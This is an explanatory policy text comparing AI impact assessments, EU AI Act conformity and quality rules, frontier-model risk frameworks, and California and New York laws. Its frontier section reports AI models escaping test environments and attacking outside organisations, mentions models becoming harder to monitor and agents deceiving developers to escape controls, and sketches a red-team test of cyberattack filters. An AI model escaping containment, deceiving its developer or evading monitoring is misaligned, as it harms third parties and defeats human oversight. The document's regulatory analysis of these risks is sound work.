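The budget office can rewrite such a memorandum without a vote in Congress. M-25-21 replaced a Biden administration memorandum from March 2024 and dropped several of its protections, including specific duties to look for discrimination and to notify people harmed by an AI-based decision.

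HUDERIA is a method for assessing the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, developed it to support its 2024 convention on AI. The organisation's AI committee adopted HUDERIA in November 2024 as non-binding guidance, and countries that join the convention may use other methods.

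Assessors using HUDERIA first analyse the context, including whether AI is a suitable answer to the problem. They then identify and involve the people the system could affect. They judge each possible harm by how likely and serious it is, how many people it would reach and whether it could be reversed. They then plan how to prevent or reduce the harms and provide remedies, and they repeat the work as circumstances change. The council could use HUDERIA to prepare its Article 27 assessment. It would then have to talk to applicants and might conclude that it should hire another recruiter instead of using AI.

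### How the four compare

| | Article 27 | Canada | M-25-21, as issued | HUDERIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A listed high-risk use by a covered deployer | A federal system that makes or supports a decision about someone's rights, privileges or interests | AI output that is a principal basis for a significant federal decision | A choice by a government or organisation |
| **Author** | The deployer | The department | The agency, with an internal reviewer | Whoever adopts the method |
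| **Publication** | A summary, if the deployer is a public authority | The final results | An inventory of AI uses and summaries of waivers, but not the assessment | Not required |
| **Consultation of affected people** | Encouraged in the recitals | Earns mitigation points | Where appropriate | A central step |
| **Does a bad result stop deployment?** | No | No, but a higher level needs more senior approval | Missing safeguards do, unless waived | It can lead to a decision not to deploy, but binds nobody |

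When a public authority registers its use of a high-risk system in the EU database, it must include a summary of the main findings of both its fundamental rights and data protection assessments. The public cannot see entries on law enforcement, migration and border control, although mistakes in those areas can deprive people of their liberty.

Canadian departments can ignore affected people with little effect on their mitigation scores. Consultation is worth at most 10 of the 77 mitigation points, and the remaining 67 are enough for the 15% deduction. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists clients and their representatives as one possible group to consult, along with industry, academics and professional associations. A department could therefore record that it had consulted outsiders without speaking to anyone its system would affect.

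None of the four specifies a level of harm at which deployment must stop. M-25-21 comes closest to a prohibition, but an agency violates it by skipping a safeguard, so an agency that has followed every step can still accept a serious risk.

### Whether organisations can assess themselves

An official who has spent a year on a project and promised savings from it has an incentive to describe its effects as moderate. The Canadian questionnaire leaves much of this to the official's judgement. Departments rate the impact on people's rights as "little to no", "moderate", "high" or "very high", and make similar choices about dignity, health and economic interests. In the example above, answers that took six points off the raw score would lower the project to Level II without any additional mitigation.

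The scoring rules can reward a department for not knowing about a risk. A department that does not know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score. This earns it less credit on questions about mitigation, but makes the project look safer on questions about risk. Some questions offer "unsure" as an answer and require an explanation, which at least shows readers what the department does not know. A cautious scoring rule would treat an unknown risk as high until the department had investigated it.

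If the council hired a consultant to do the impact assessment, the consultant would still have to ask the council how its recruiters behave in busy weeks, and would depend on the council for further work. The council's own staff can also redesign the process when they find a problem. Most proposals therefore keep self-assessment and add an outside check.

Publication is the simplest check on an impact assessment. The Government of Canada's open data portal, for example, includes the immigration department's assessment of a system that helps decide who is eligible to extend a study permit. An immigration lawyer who sees every week how the system affects students can compare those effects with the department's description. The government also used published assessments to compile its first register of federal AI systems in 2025. Publishing an assessment does little good if nobody reads it,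 and officials who expect journalists to read it may write more blandly. But they also have to commit to specific answers, which a court or a parliamentary committee can later hold against them.

Expert review is a stronger check because somebody has to read the assessment before the system goes live. Canada requires it at Levels II to IV (Government of Canada, 2025), and the directive makes departments publish the review or a plain-language summary. However, the department chooses the reviewer, who can be a contractor it pays. More seriously, the department's own answers determine whether it needs a review, so a department that scores its project at Level I avoids the person most likely to question the score. Reviewing a random sample of Level I projects would close much of this gap at modest cost.

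A regulator's template makes evasive answers easier to spot. If ten councils answer the same questions about the same CV tool, an authority can notice that nine report a risk to people with career gaps and one does not. The EU is well placed to make such comparisons because deployers must send their completed questionnaires to the authority. The authority will need time to compare them, though, and if deployers can fill in the template automatically, all ten councils could submit identical answers copied from the vendor's sales material.

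Templates also need revision as officials learn how people answer them. In the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, the Canadian team behind the questionnaire described it as a work in progress. The 2025 revision added more detailed questions about systems and their effects, and more space to explain the answers.

The most useful change to a European template would be to require checkable predictions. If the council predicts 280 wrongful rejections a year among people with career gaps, it can ask two recruiters to reread a random sample of rejected CVs after twelve months and compare the result with its prediction.

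## Quality systems, conformity checks and monitoring after release

The council's impact assessment relies on error rates that the firm measured itself. The AI Act requires the firm to run a quality management system, assess its own CV-screening tool against the requirements, and monitor the tool after the sale. These duties take the place of an outside check before the sale.

### The quality management system

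Article 17 requires the provider of a high-risk system to write down policies, procedures and instructions on at least thirteen matters. The left column below condenses the list on the European Commission's *Article 17* page. The right column shows what the CV firm might write.

| Element | The CV firm's procedure |
|---|---|
| Strategy for complying with the law, including changes to the system | The compliance manager decides whether an update needs a new conformity assessment. |
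| Design and design checks | A developer who did not design a feature reviews it. |
| Development and quality control | The firm releases nothing while a serious known fault remains. |
| Tests before, during and after development | Staff repeat the group tests on every retrained version. |
| Standards, or other means of meeting the requirements | The file lists each standard and the firm's own methods where none exists. |
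| Data management | Two people approve any new CVs for training. |
| Risk management | The firm reviews its risks after each retraining. |
| Monitoring after sale | Customers send in error checks every quarter. |
| Reporting serious incidents | A named person, with a deputy, decides whether to report. |
| Communication with authorities, customers and others | One address receives all official requests. |
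| Record-keeping | The firm keeps the file for every version it has sold. |
| Resources, including security of supply | The firm has tested a second language model in case its supplier withdraws the first. |
| Responsibilities of managers and staff | The managing director answers for the whole system. |

Risk management, monitoring and incident reporting also have their own articles. Including them in the quality system requires the firm to assign the work to somebody, so it continues when the developer who runs the group tests leaves. The written procedures also give an inspector an easy place to start. If the procedures require group tests on every version and the file for version 2.4 contains none, the firm has broken its own rules, and the inspector can establish this without deciding whether the tool is biased.

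Providers may scale the quality system to their size, so one person in a ten-person company could reasonably handle records, official requests and incident reports, but the company could not skip the group tests. The 2026 amendments in the Official Journal of the European Union also let small and medium-sized companies simplify certain elements of the system, which the 2024 Act had allowed only for companies with fewer than ten staff. A company loses this option if it has partner or linked enterprises, which broadly means that another business owns at least a quarter of it, with exceptions for some investors such as venture capital funds. The Commission must write guidelines on which elements qualify, but the Act sets no deadline.

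Companies in some regulated industries can build on their existing compliance systems. Medical device makers may add the missing elements to the quality system that device law already requires. A bank that follows EU rules on internal governance automatically meets Article 17, except for its requirements on risk management, monitoring and incident reporting.

### EN 18286 and what it leaves out

EN 18286:2026 is the first standard written for the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. If a provider follows the standard, its quality system is now presumed to comply, and an authority that disagrees would have to show what is wrong with it.

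EN 18286 sets requirements and gives guidance for creating, running and maintaining a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* explains that the standard applies to AI providers in any sector and covers governance, control over the AI system's life cycle, and documentation. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* describes the draft as designed to cover Article 17 comprehensively.

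CEN-CENELEC's announcement that the standard "changes everything" overstates what it does for a provider. Articles 9 to 15 set separate requirements for the AI system itself, on risk, data, documentation, logs, instructions, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. A quality standard can require the CV firm to test each version and have a manager approve the results. But if the manager approves a version that misses 25% of qualified applicants with a career gap, the tool may still break the law even though the firm followed its procedure.

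Many companies already hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard on managing AI. It applies to organisations that develop, supply or use AI, and lets each of them select the controls that suit its own risks. BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared it with Article 17 for a webinar:

| What Article 17 requires | What ISO/IEC 42001 offers |
|---|---|
| A compliance strategy, including conformity assessment | Nothing |
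| Design, verification and validation of each AI system | Requirements for processes, with controls the organisation selects |
| Data management | Controls the organisation selects |
| Monitoring of the system after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
| Serious-incident reporting | Nothing |
| Communication with authorities and notified bodies | Nothing |

BSI also sells certification and training, so it gains if companies conclude that they need both standards. Still, the gaps are plausible, since an international standard is unlikely to contain the EU's reporting deadlines. The CV firm could reuse much of its ISO/IEC 42001 work, such as staff training and internal audits, but the certificate would not give it a presumption of compliance. A council that asks for the certificate in a tender should not treat it as evidence that the tool meets the AI Act. ISO 9001, the general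 quality standard, matches Article 17 less closely because it focuses on customer satisfaction. The firm's customer is the council, whose interest in fast recruitment may conflict with applicants' interest in a fair reading of their CVs.

The other standards are late. CEN and CENELEC announced in October 2025 that they aimed to deliver the set by the fourth quarter of 2026, according to Longterm Wiki. By early December the Commission had cited only EN 18286. The risk-management standard was still a draft, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) shows that the cybersecurity standard was also a draft in July.

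The Spanish AI regulator AESIA publishes a free, non-binding guide to the quality system, but it lists the quality standard under the risk-management standard's number. A firm that used this number to order the standard would buy the wrong document. The 2026 amendments require the Commission to request standards that cover both the AI Act and product law. Such standards would help a maker of surgical robots, but they will build on AI standards that mostly do not exist yet.

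### Which systems need an outside check

The AI Act offers two conformity procedures for the listed high-risk uses. The provider checks its own system under internal control, while a notified body examines the quality system and the technical file under the other procedure. The table combines the rules on the European Commission's *Article 43* page with the 2026 changes for regulated products.

| System | Procedure |
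|---|---|
| Biometric system whose provider fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider chooses between internal control and a notified body |
| Any other high-risk biometric system | Notified body |
| Systems in the other seven listed areas, including hiring | Internal control |
| AI in a regulated product, even if its use is also listed | The procedure in the product law, extended to the AI requirements |

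Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt when standards are missing or inadequate. If a biometric system that needs an outside check is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

Because the standards are late, more companies will need an outside check by a notified body. A biometrics company can choose internal control only if it has applied standards for the system requirements, which EN 18286 does not cover. Some product laws let manufacturers certify their own products if they follow harmonised standards, but a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do this only if standards or common specifications also cover all the AI requirements. If the remaining standards are not ready when the duties begin, these companies will all need notified bodies at the same time.

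A provider applies to a notified body of its choice and declares that it has not made the same application to another. The body checks the quality system against Article 17 and the technical file against the system requirements. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, the body can get full access to the training, validation and testing data if needed, ask for more evidence, and run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. For example, it could test a face-recognition system on photographs it takes of volunteers whom the developers have never seen. It may examine the trained model's internal parameters only if all other reasonable means of checking conformity have failed.

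If the system complies, the body issues a certificate. If it fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again. After certification, the body audits the provider periodically, and the provider must tell the body about planned changes that could affect compliance.

Notified bodies need their own approval, and the 2026 amendments created codes for the products and technologies that each body may assess. A body that wants to examine surgical robots guided by cameras would apply under one code for medical devices and another for AI that processes images and video. This should prevent a body that specialises in lifts from certifying emotion recognition systems, but a country with many notified bodies may still have none approved for a particular product.

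Bodies already approved under product law may for now assess AI in products covered by that law, provided their AI expertise and independence have been checked. They must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to a recital, this temporary power lasts 18 months from July 2026, so it would end six months before the duties for regulated products begin. A device maker should therefore ask its usual notified body soon whether it expects to have the new approval in time.

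### The firm's own assessment

The CV firm uses internal control. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. In February 2028, a month before the first sale, the firm checks that its quality system meets Article 17 and examines the technical file to judge whether the tool meets the requirements. It also checks that the development process and the monitoring plan match the file. If the file contains test results for version 2.1 but the firm intends to sell version 2.2, it has to repeat the tests before going ahead.

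The procedure does not require the person checking the tool to be independent of the people who built it. In a small firm, the same person may do both, and will tend to miss the same fault twice. The firm could reduce this problem with little extra work by asking a developer from another project to repeat the group tests from the raw data.

The managing director then signs the EU declaration of conformity, which identifies the tool and any standards the firm applied, and states that the firm issues it on its sole responsibility. Because the tool processes personal data, the declaration must also state that the tool complies with data protection law. The firm puts a digital CE marking on the screen from which recruiters open the tool. If a notified body had taken part in the assessment, its identification number would follow the marking. This marking has no number, so the council can tell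 that the firm assessed itself.

Finally, the firm registers itself and the tool in the EU database before the sale, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 49 Registration* sets out. The entry includes the tool's purpose, a short description of its inputs and logic, the declaration, and the instructions for use. A rejected applicant who cannot see the technical file can still read in the entry what the firm told recruiters about the tool's accuracy. Critical infrastructure systems go into national registers instead.

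### Systems that providers exempt themselves

Article 6(3) and (4) let a provider avoid most of these steps by documenting why a system with a listed use is exempt. The seller of a program that only converts CVs to a common file format could probably use this exemption, but the CV firm could not, because scoring applicants almost certainly counts as profiling.

Parliament and the Council kept the registration of exempt systems, which a recital to the final regulation calls "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But they removed from the form the provider's short summary of its reasons for claiming the exemption and the list of member states where it sells the system.

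The database will therefore show that the seller of the converter relied on the "narrow procedural task" condition, but not why the condition applies. An authority can still demand the written assessment, but a journalist or competitor who suspects that the program also ranks applicants cannot. A Portuguese inspector also cannot tell from the entry whether anyone sells the program in Portugal. The change saves providers little work, because they must write down their reasons anyway and presumably know where they sell.

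If an authority finds that a system is high-risk after all, it can order the provider to meet all the requirements. It can also fine a provider that misclassified the system to avoid them.

### Monitoring after the sale

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform for as long as customers use them. According to the definition that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the aim is to notice when a system needs immediate corrective or preventive action.

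The firm can detect faults that no single customer could. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 7% of applicants with a long career gap, as in the earlier tests. A council takes a random sample of 300 such applicants and has two recruiters reread the CVs of those the tool rejected. By chance alone, the measured error rate could easily fall between about 4% and 10%. If the true rate rose to 10%, the council would have only about an even chance of noticing the increase.

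If four councils each checked 300 applicants and the firm combined the results, the range would narrow to between about 5.5% and 8.5%. The firm would then notice the same rise more than nine times in ten. The firm depends on its customers for these checks, so it should require them in the sales contract.

The 2024 Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan by February 2026, but the Digital Omnibus replaced the template with guidance and a voluntary one, due by 2 September 2027. The official reason is to let providers fit their monitoring to their own organisation. A medical imaging company and a CV firm do need different plans, but inspectors will find it harder to compare two CV firms if each uses its own format. The guidance is due only three months before the duties for listed uses begin, so careful firms will already have written their plans when it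 arrives.

### Reporting serious incidents

A serious incident is a malfunction or other event involving an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the harms below. The deadlines come from the European Commission's *Article 73* page.

| What happened | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
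| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. The provider has to report sooner if it has already established that the system caused or probably caused the harm. It may send an incomplete report and add the details later.

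If the CV firm has to report an incident, it will most likely be a breach of discrimination law. The 15-day limit may not apply, because the Act's definition of a widespread infringement includes the same unlawful practice by one operator in at least three member states at once. If councils in three member states use the tool and the same fault discriminates in all of them, the firm may have only two days to report it.

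It may be hard to say when that period starts. Suppose a quarterly review shows that the tool now wrongly rejects 12% of applicants with career gaps. This does not prove discrimination, and the firm's lawyers could argue for weeks about whether discrimination occurred. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the threshold for seriousness as vague and questions whether countries will interpret it the same way. The firm would be safest sending an incomplete report rather than waiting.

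The European Commission was required to give providers guidance on reporting under Article 73 by 2 August 2025 and published a draft that September. According to *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), reporting should give authorities an early warning of harmful patterns and make providers accountable. These aims partly conflict. Early warning works best when firms report doubtful cases freely, but a firm that expects a report to lead to a fine will want to be certain first. The separate duty to monitor is also important, because a firm that never measures its error rates has nothing to report.

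After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must inform the authorities before changing the system in any way that could hide the cause. The CV firm would want to retrain its tool quickly, but it should keep a working copy of the faulty version and tell the authority before releasing the new one. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must inform the Commission immediately. If the incident involves fundamental rights, it must also tell the bodies that protect them, such as an equality commission.

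Medical device makers already report injuries and deaths under device law, so Article 73 requires them to report only breaches of fundamental rights obligations. Companies that the AI Office supervises report to it, and providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate reporting duties.

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but nobody has to report yet, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

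### Fines

Article 99 sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking most of the duties on providers and deployers. A company that gives an authority or notified body incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever amount is lower. The 2026 amendments extended this rule to small mid-caps for both kinds of fine.

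| Company | Annual turnover | Maximum for breaking most duties | Maximum for misleading information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The CV firm | €4 million | €120,000 | €40,000 |
| Small mid-cap | €120 million | €3.6 million | €1.2 million |
| Large company | €10 billion | €300 million | €100 million |

The 2021 cost study's formula gives a first-year cost of €177,000 or more for a ten-person company's quality system, which is higher than the CV firm's maximum fine. The fine alone might therefore not deter a firm from skipping the system, even allowing for the fact that the estimate assumes the stricter procedures for medical devices. Skipping it would still be unwise, because an authority can also order the firm to withdraw the tool, which could end a business with a single product.

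The €15 million limit covers breaches of the quality system and conformity assessment requirements, but the list does not include Article 73. If the CV firm had proper reporting procedures but still reported an incident late, the penalty would depend on national law and could range from a warning to a fine. The AI Office can fine the companies it supervises for breaking any applicable provision, so the same late report could cost one of them up to 3% of its turnover. Each member state also decides how far it will fine public authorities, so a council that ignores its duties may pay nothing in some countries.

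### Private standards and self-assessment

The objection that private standards bodies make choices about values applies less to EN 18286, the quality standard, than to the risk-management standard, because EN 18286 mainly concerns how a company organises its work. But procedures can reflect values too. For example, requiring firms to consult job applicants would cost the firms more, and give applicants more influence, than only recommending it.

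Defenders reply that the standards committee is more open than its critics suggest. Smith counts 17 partner or liaison organisations that can comment on drafts, including the European Trade Union Confederation, the consumer organisation ANEC and Equinet, the network of equality bodies. ANEC reports in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that it contributed to the quality standard from the start and argued for stronger consumer protection. Its support is some evidence of openness, since a consumer group has little reason to praise a standard written only for industry. However, these organisations do not vote as the national standards bodies do. A company can also usually spare an engineer for years of meetings more easily than an equality body can.

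The Commission makes the final decision on whether a standard gives a presumption of compliance, but the public must be able to read a standard to criticise it. Standards bodies sell their documents, and iTeh charges even for the cybersecurity draft. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest justified free access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The ruling helps an applicant who wants to know which rules the firm followed, but it does not cover drafts, and people can influence a standard only while it is a draft.

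Letting most providers check themselves is harder to defend. The practical argument for it is that there may be too few notified bodies with the right expertise, and a long queue would delay good products along with bad ones. Notified bodies are not fully independent either, because the provider chooses and pays them. But a notified body can test the CV tool on applications the firm has never seen, and it has less to lose than the firm if the result is bad.

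The Act lets the Commission extend outside checks to hiring and the other listed areas without new legislation. Before doing so, the Commission must consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. But evidence about internal control will come mainly from inspections after December 2027. If authorities inspect few systems, they will find few failures, and self-assessment will appear more effective than it is.

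The Commission could also require only part of the outside procedure. A notified body could, for example, test a hiring tool on the body's own set of CVs and leave the quality system to the firm. This would cost much less than a full audit and check the error rates that the council and its applicants depend on.

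## Documentation and risk frameworks for general-purpose and frontier models

The duties of the firm that sells the CV-screening tool all depend on the tool's intended purpose. The language model inside the tool has no single intended purpose, because its supplier's customers choose how to use it. The same model can rank job applicants, write software and search a bank's network for security holes, and nobody can measure its error rate for uses that customers have not yet invented. The AI Act therefore regulates general-purpose models mainly by their capabilities. Providers must describe their models to regulators and to the firms that build on them. Providers of the most advanced models, often called frontier models, must also look for dangers to society as a whole.

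### Which models the rules cover

In most cases, a model's classification under the EU AI Act depends on how much computation was used to train it. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Above 10²⁵ calculations, the Act presumes that the model is capable enough to pose systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that only the most advanced models could cause.

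Engineers estimate the number of calculations needed to train a model by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal numbers) and the number of tokens (fragments of words) in its training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations, just above the EU threshold.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the computing threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate an equally capable model below the threshold. Computing power is easy to estimate before training ends, but it is a rough guide to danger because better methods produce the same abilities with less computation. The number of models above the threshold also keeps growing. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models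 assumed that the strictest duties would cover 5 to 15 companies. Their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. The Commission can raise the threshold without new legislation.

The CV firm does not take on these duties by adapting its supplier's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, it would become the provider of a new model only if its changes used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, an amount no small firm could afford.

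### What every provider documents

Article 53, in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, requires four things:

- technical documentation with the contents listed in Annex XI, for the AI Office and national authorities on request
- information for firms that build the model into their systems, listed in Annex XII
- a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- a public summary of the content used for training

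Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its parameters and architecture, are exempt from the first two obligations unless the model poses systemic risk. Annex XI resembles the design and data entries in the technical file for high-risk systems, but adds the computing power and energy used in training. Annex XII is shorter and focuses on what a firm needs to integrate the model.

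The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission and which appeared in July 2025, combines both annexes in one form. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* marks who may see each item:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Firms building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | A range | A range |
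| Types of data source, such as web pages or user data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider obtained and selected the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measures to detect bias in the training data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computing power used for training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Hardware and software needed to run the model | No | No | Yes |

The CV firm therefore does not automatically learn how its supplier checked the training data for bias, although it has to explain its own tool's bias to an inspector. It can ask the supplier, and according to AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), signatories must normally answer within 14 days if the firm needs the information to understand the model or comply with the Act. The form recommends 200 words on measures against bias and 400 on the whole training process, so even the AI Office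 may not learn much from the form alone, though it can request more.

Signatories keep earlier versions of the form for ten years after the model goes on the market, so an inspector could find out what the supplier knew about the model when the CV firm bought it.

The public summary is mainly for copyright holders. The Commission's template requires providers to describe the types of content they used and, for web pages, to name the sites that contributed most. The summary also shows whether the provider trained the model on its users' data, as Mishcon de Reya points out. A newspaper can look for its site in the list, but cannot find out which articles the provider copied. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

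### Tiers, tests and limits for the most advanced models

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must test the model (including by attacking it as a hostile user would), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and other cyberattacks. The Code's safety and security chapter sets out a procedure for meeting these duties because the Act does not.

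A signatory first writes a safety and security framework, the plan it will apply to its models. It must approve the framework at least two weeks before selling a new model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The framework must cover at least four dangers: help with cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people. METR, a research group that tests AI models, has published a free sample framework organized around the same four dangers.

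For each danger, the signatory defines risk tiers in terms of what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The signatory also writes down which safeguards each tier requires and forecasts when it expects its models to reach the next one. An invented developer might use these tiers for cyberattacks, based on a test in which the model tries to break into 50 simulated company networks:

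| Tier | Networks the model takes over | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–9 | Routine monitoring for misuse |
| 2 | 10–29 | Filters that block requests for attacks, stronger protection against theft |
| 3 | 30 or more | No release |

Suppose a new model takes control of seven networks in ordinary tests and nine after specialists give it better tools. That would put it in tier 1, but the Code requires a safety margin because testers may miss some of a model's abilities. With a margin of two networks, the developer must treat the result as eleven and apply the safeguards for tier 2. The developer adds the filters and hires outside specialists to try to bypass them. Under the framework, the risk is acceptable only if nobody succeeds within 100 hours. If somebody succeeds after 12 hours, the developer has to improve the filters and test again, or hold back the model.

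A competitor whose second tier starts at 20 networks could release an equally capable model without filters. The Code does not set this threshold, but the competitor would have to justify its choice to the AI Office.

The signatory reports the outcome in a model report, which the AI Office should receive by the day the model goes on sale. The report explains why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. It includes the test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, so officials can see whether a model failed a task or refused to try it. Signatories update the report when something undermines their reasoning, and normally at least every six months for their most capable models. If the AI Office accepts that a signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory can send the full report up to 15 business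 days late, provided it sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead.

Signatories publish only summaries of the framework and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The Code's deadlines for incident reports largely match those for high-risk systems, but it adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. The company must report an incident even if it only has reasonable grounds to suspect that its model was involved.

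### Who signed the Code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act (Euronews, 2025). Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

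A company that doesn't sign the EU code of practice has the same legal duties but must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. They do not get a presumption of compliance, which only a harmonised standard can give. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested such a standard for general-purpose models by October 2026.

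### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

Only the Commission, acting through the AI Office, enforces these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order a company to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

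The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler's company, which represents model providers in the EU, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

Two incidents made the requests more urgent. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post (高, 2026, in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). In September, Commission spokesman Thomas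 Regnier said the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission later asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

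A case could fail because the incident falls outside the Act's scope, a doubt that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raised. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. However, the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that stem from a model's development. An agent that attacks a real company is clearly operating in the real world, but its developer did not choose to test it there. The Commission's position would be stronger if the model was already on the market, or if the incident showed that the company's risk assessment for its other models was inadequate. If the courts read the exclusion broadly, the Act will not cover some of the most dangerous work on a model, which takes place before it goes on the market.

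### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 and applies from 1 January 2027. Amendments in March 2026 brought it close to California's text. Both laws focus on catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

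| | EU: Article 55 and the Code | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training threshold** | 10²⁵ calculations | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| **Revenue threshold** | None | Over $500 million a year for the main duties | Over $500 million a year |
| **Framework** | Full text to the AI Office, public summary if necessary | Published, with redactions allowed | Published, with redactions allowed |
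| **Incident deadline** | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| **Maximum penalty** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| **Whistleblowers** | General EU whistleblower law, and a reporting tool at the AI Office | Specific protection for safety staff | No specific protection |

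The hypothetical model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations would have to meet the EU requirements, but neither American law would apply to its developer unless it also trained a model using about eight times as much compute. For the biggest companies, the difference in penalties matters more. A developer with $20 billion in turnover risks fines of up to $600 million in the EU, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

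The American laws make more information public, because a large developer must publish its framework and a report with each new frontier model. In California, the developer must also send summaries to the state, normally every three months, of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The Californian law therefore covers some pre-release activity that the EU may struggle to regulate.

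California defines a reportable incident more narrowly than the European Code, under which a serious cyberattack is enough. In California, an agent that broke into another company's servers without injuring anyone would probably count only if it caused a catastrophe, or if it deceived its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. New York's shorter deadline will get information to its officials sooner, though the first report may contain little beyond the fact that an incident occurred.

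SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic dangers, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. A software engineer who notices a falsified test result would have to rely on general labour law, as all employees do in New York. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company followed its framework, so enforcement in New York will depend more on what the company chooses to disclose.

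### What companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how they built their main model, what it can do and how people use it. For the 2025 edition, the researchers assessed 13 companies, using reports from the companies or, where a company submitted none, public information. The table compares the scores with the Commission's list of signatories.

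| Company | Score | Signed the Code? |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Yes |
| Writer | 72 | Yes |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | No |
| Anthropic | 46 | Yes |
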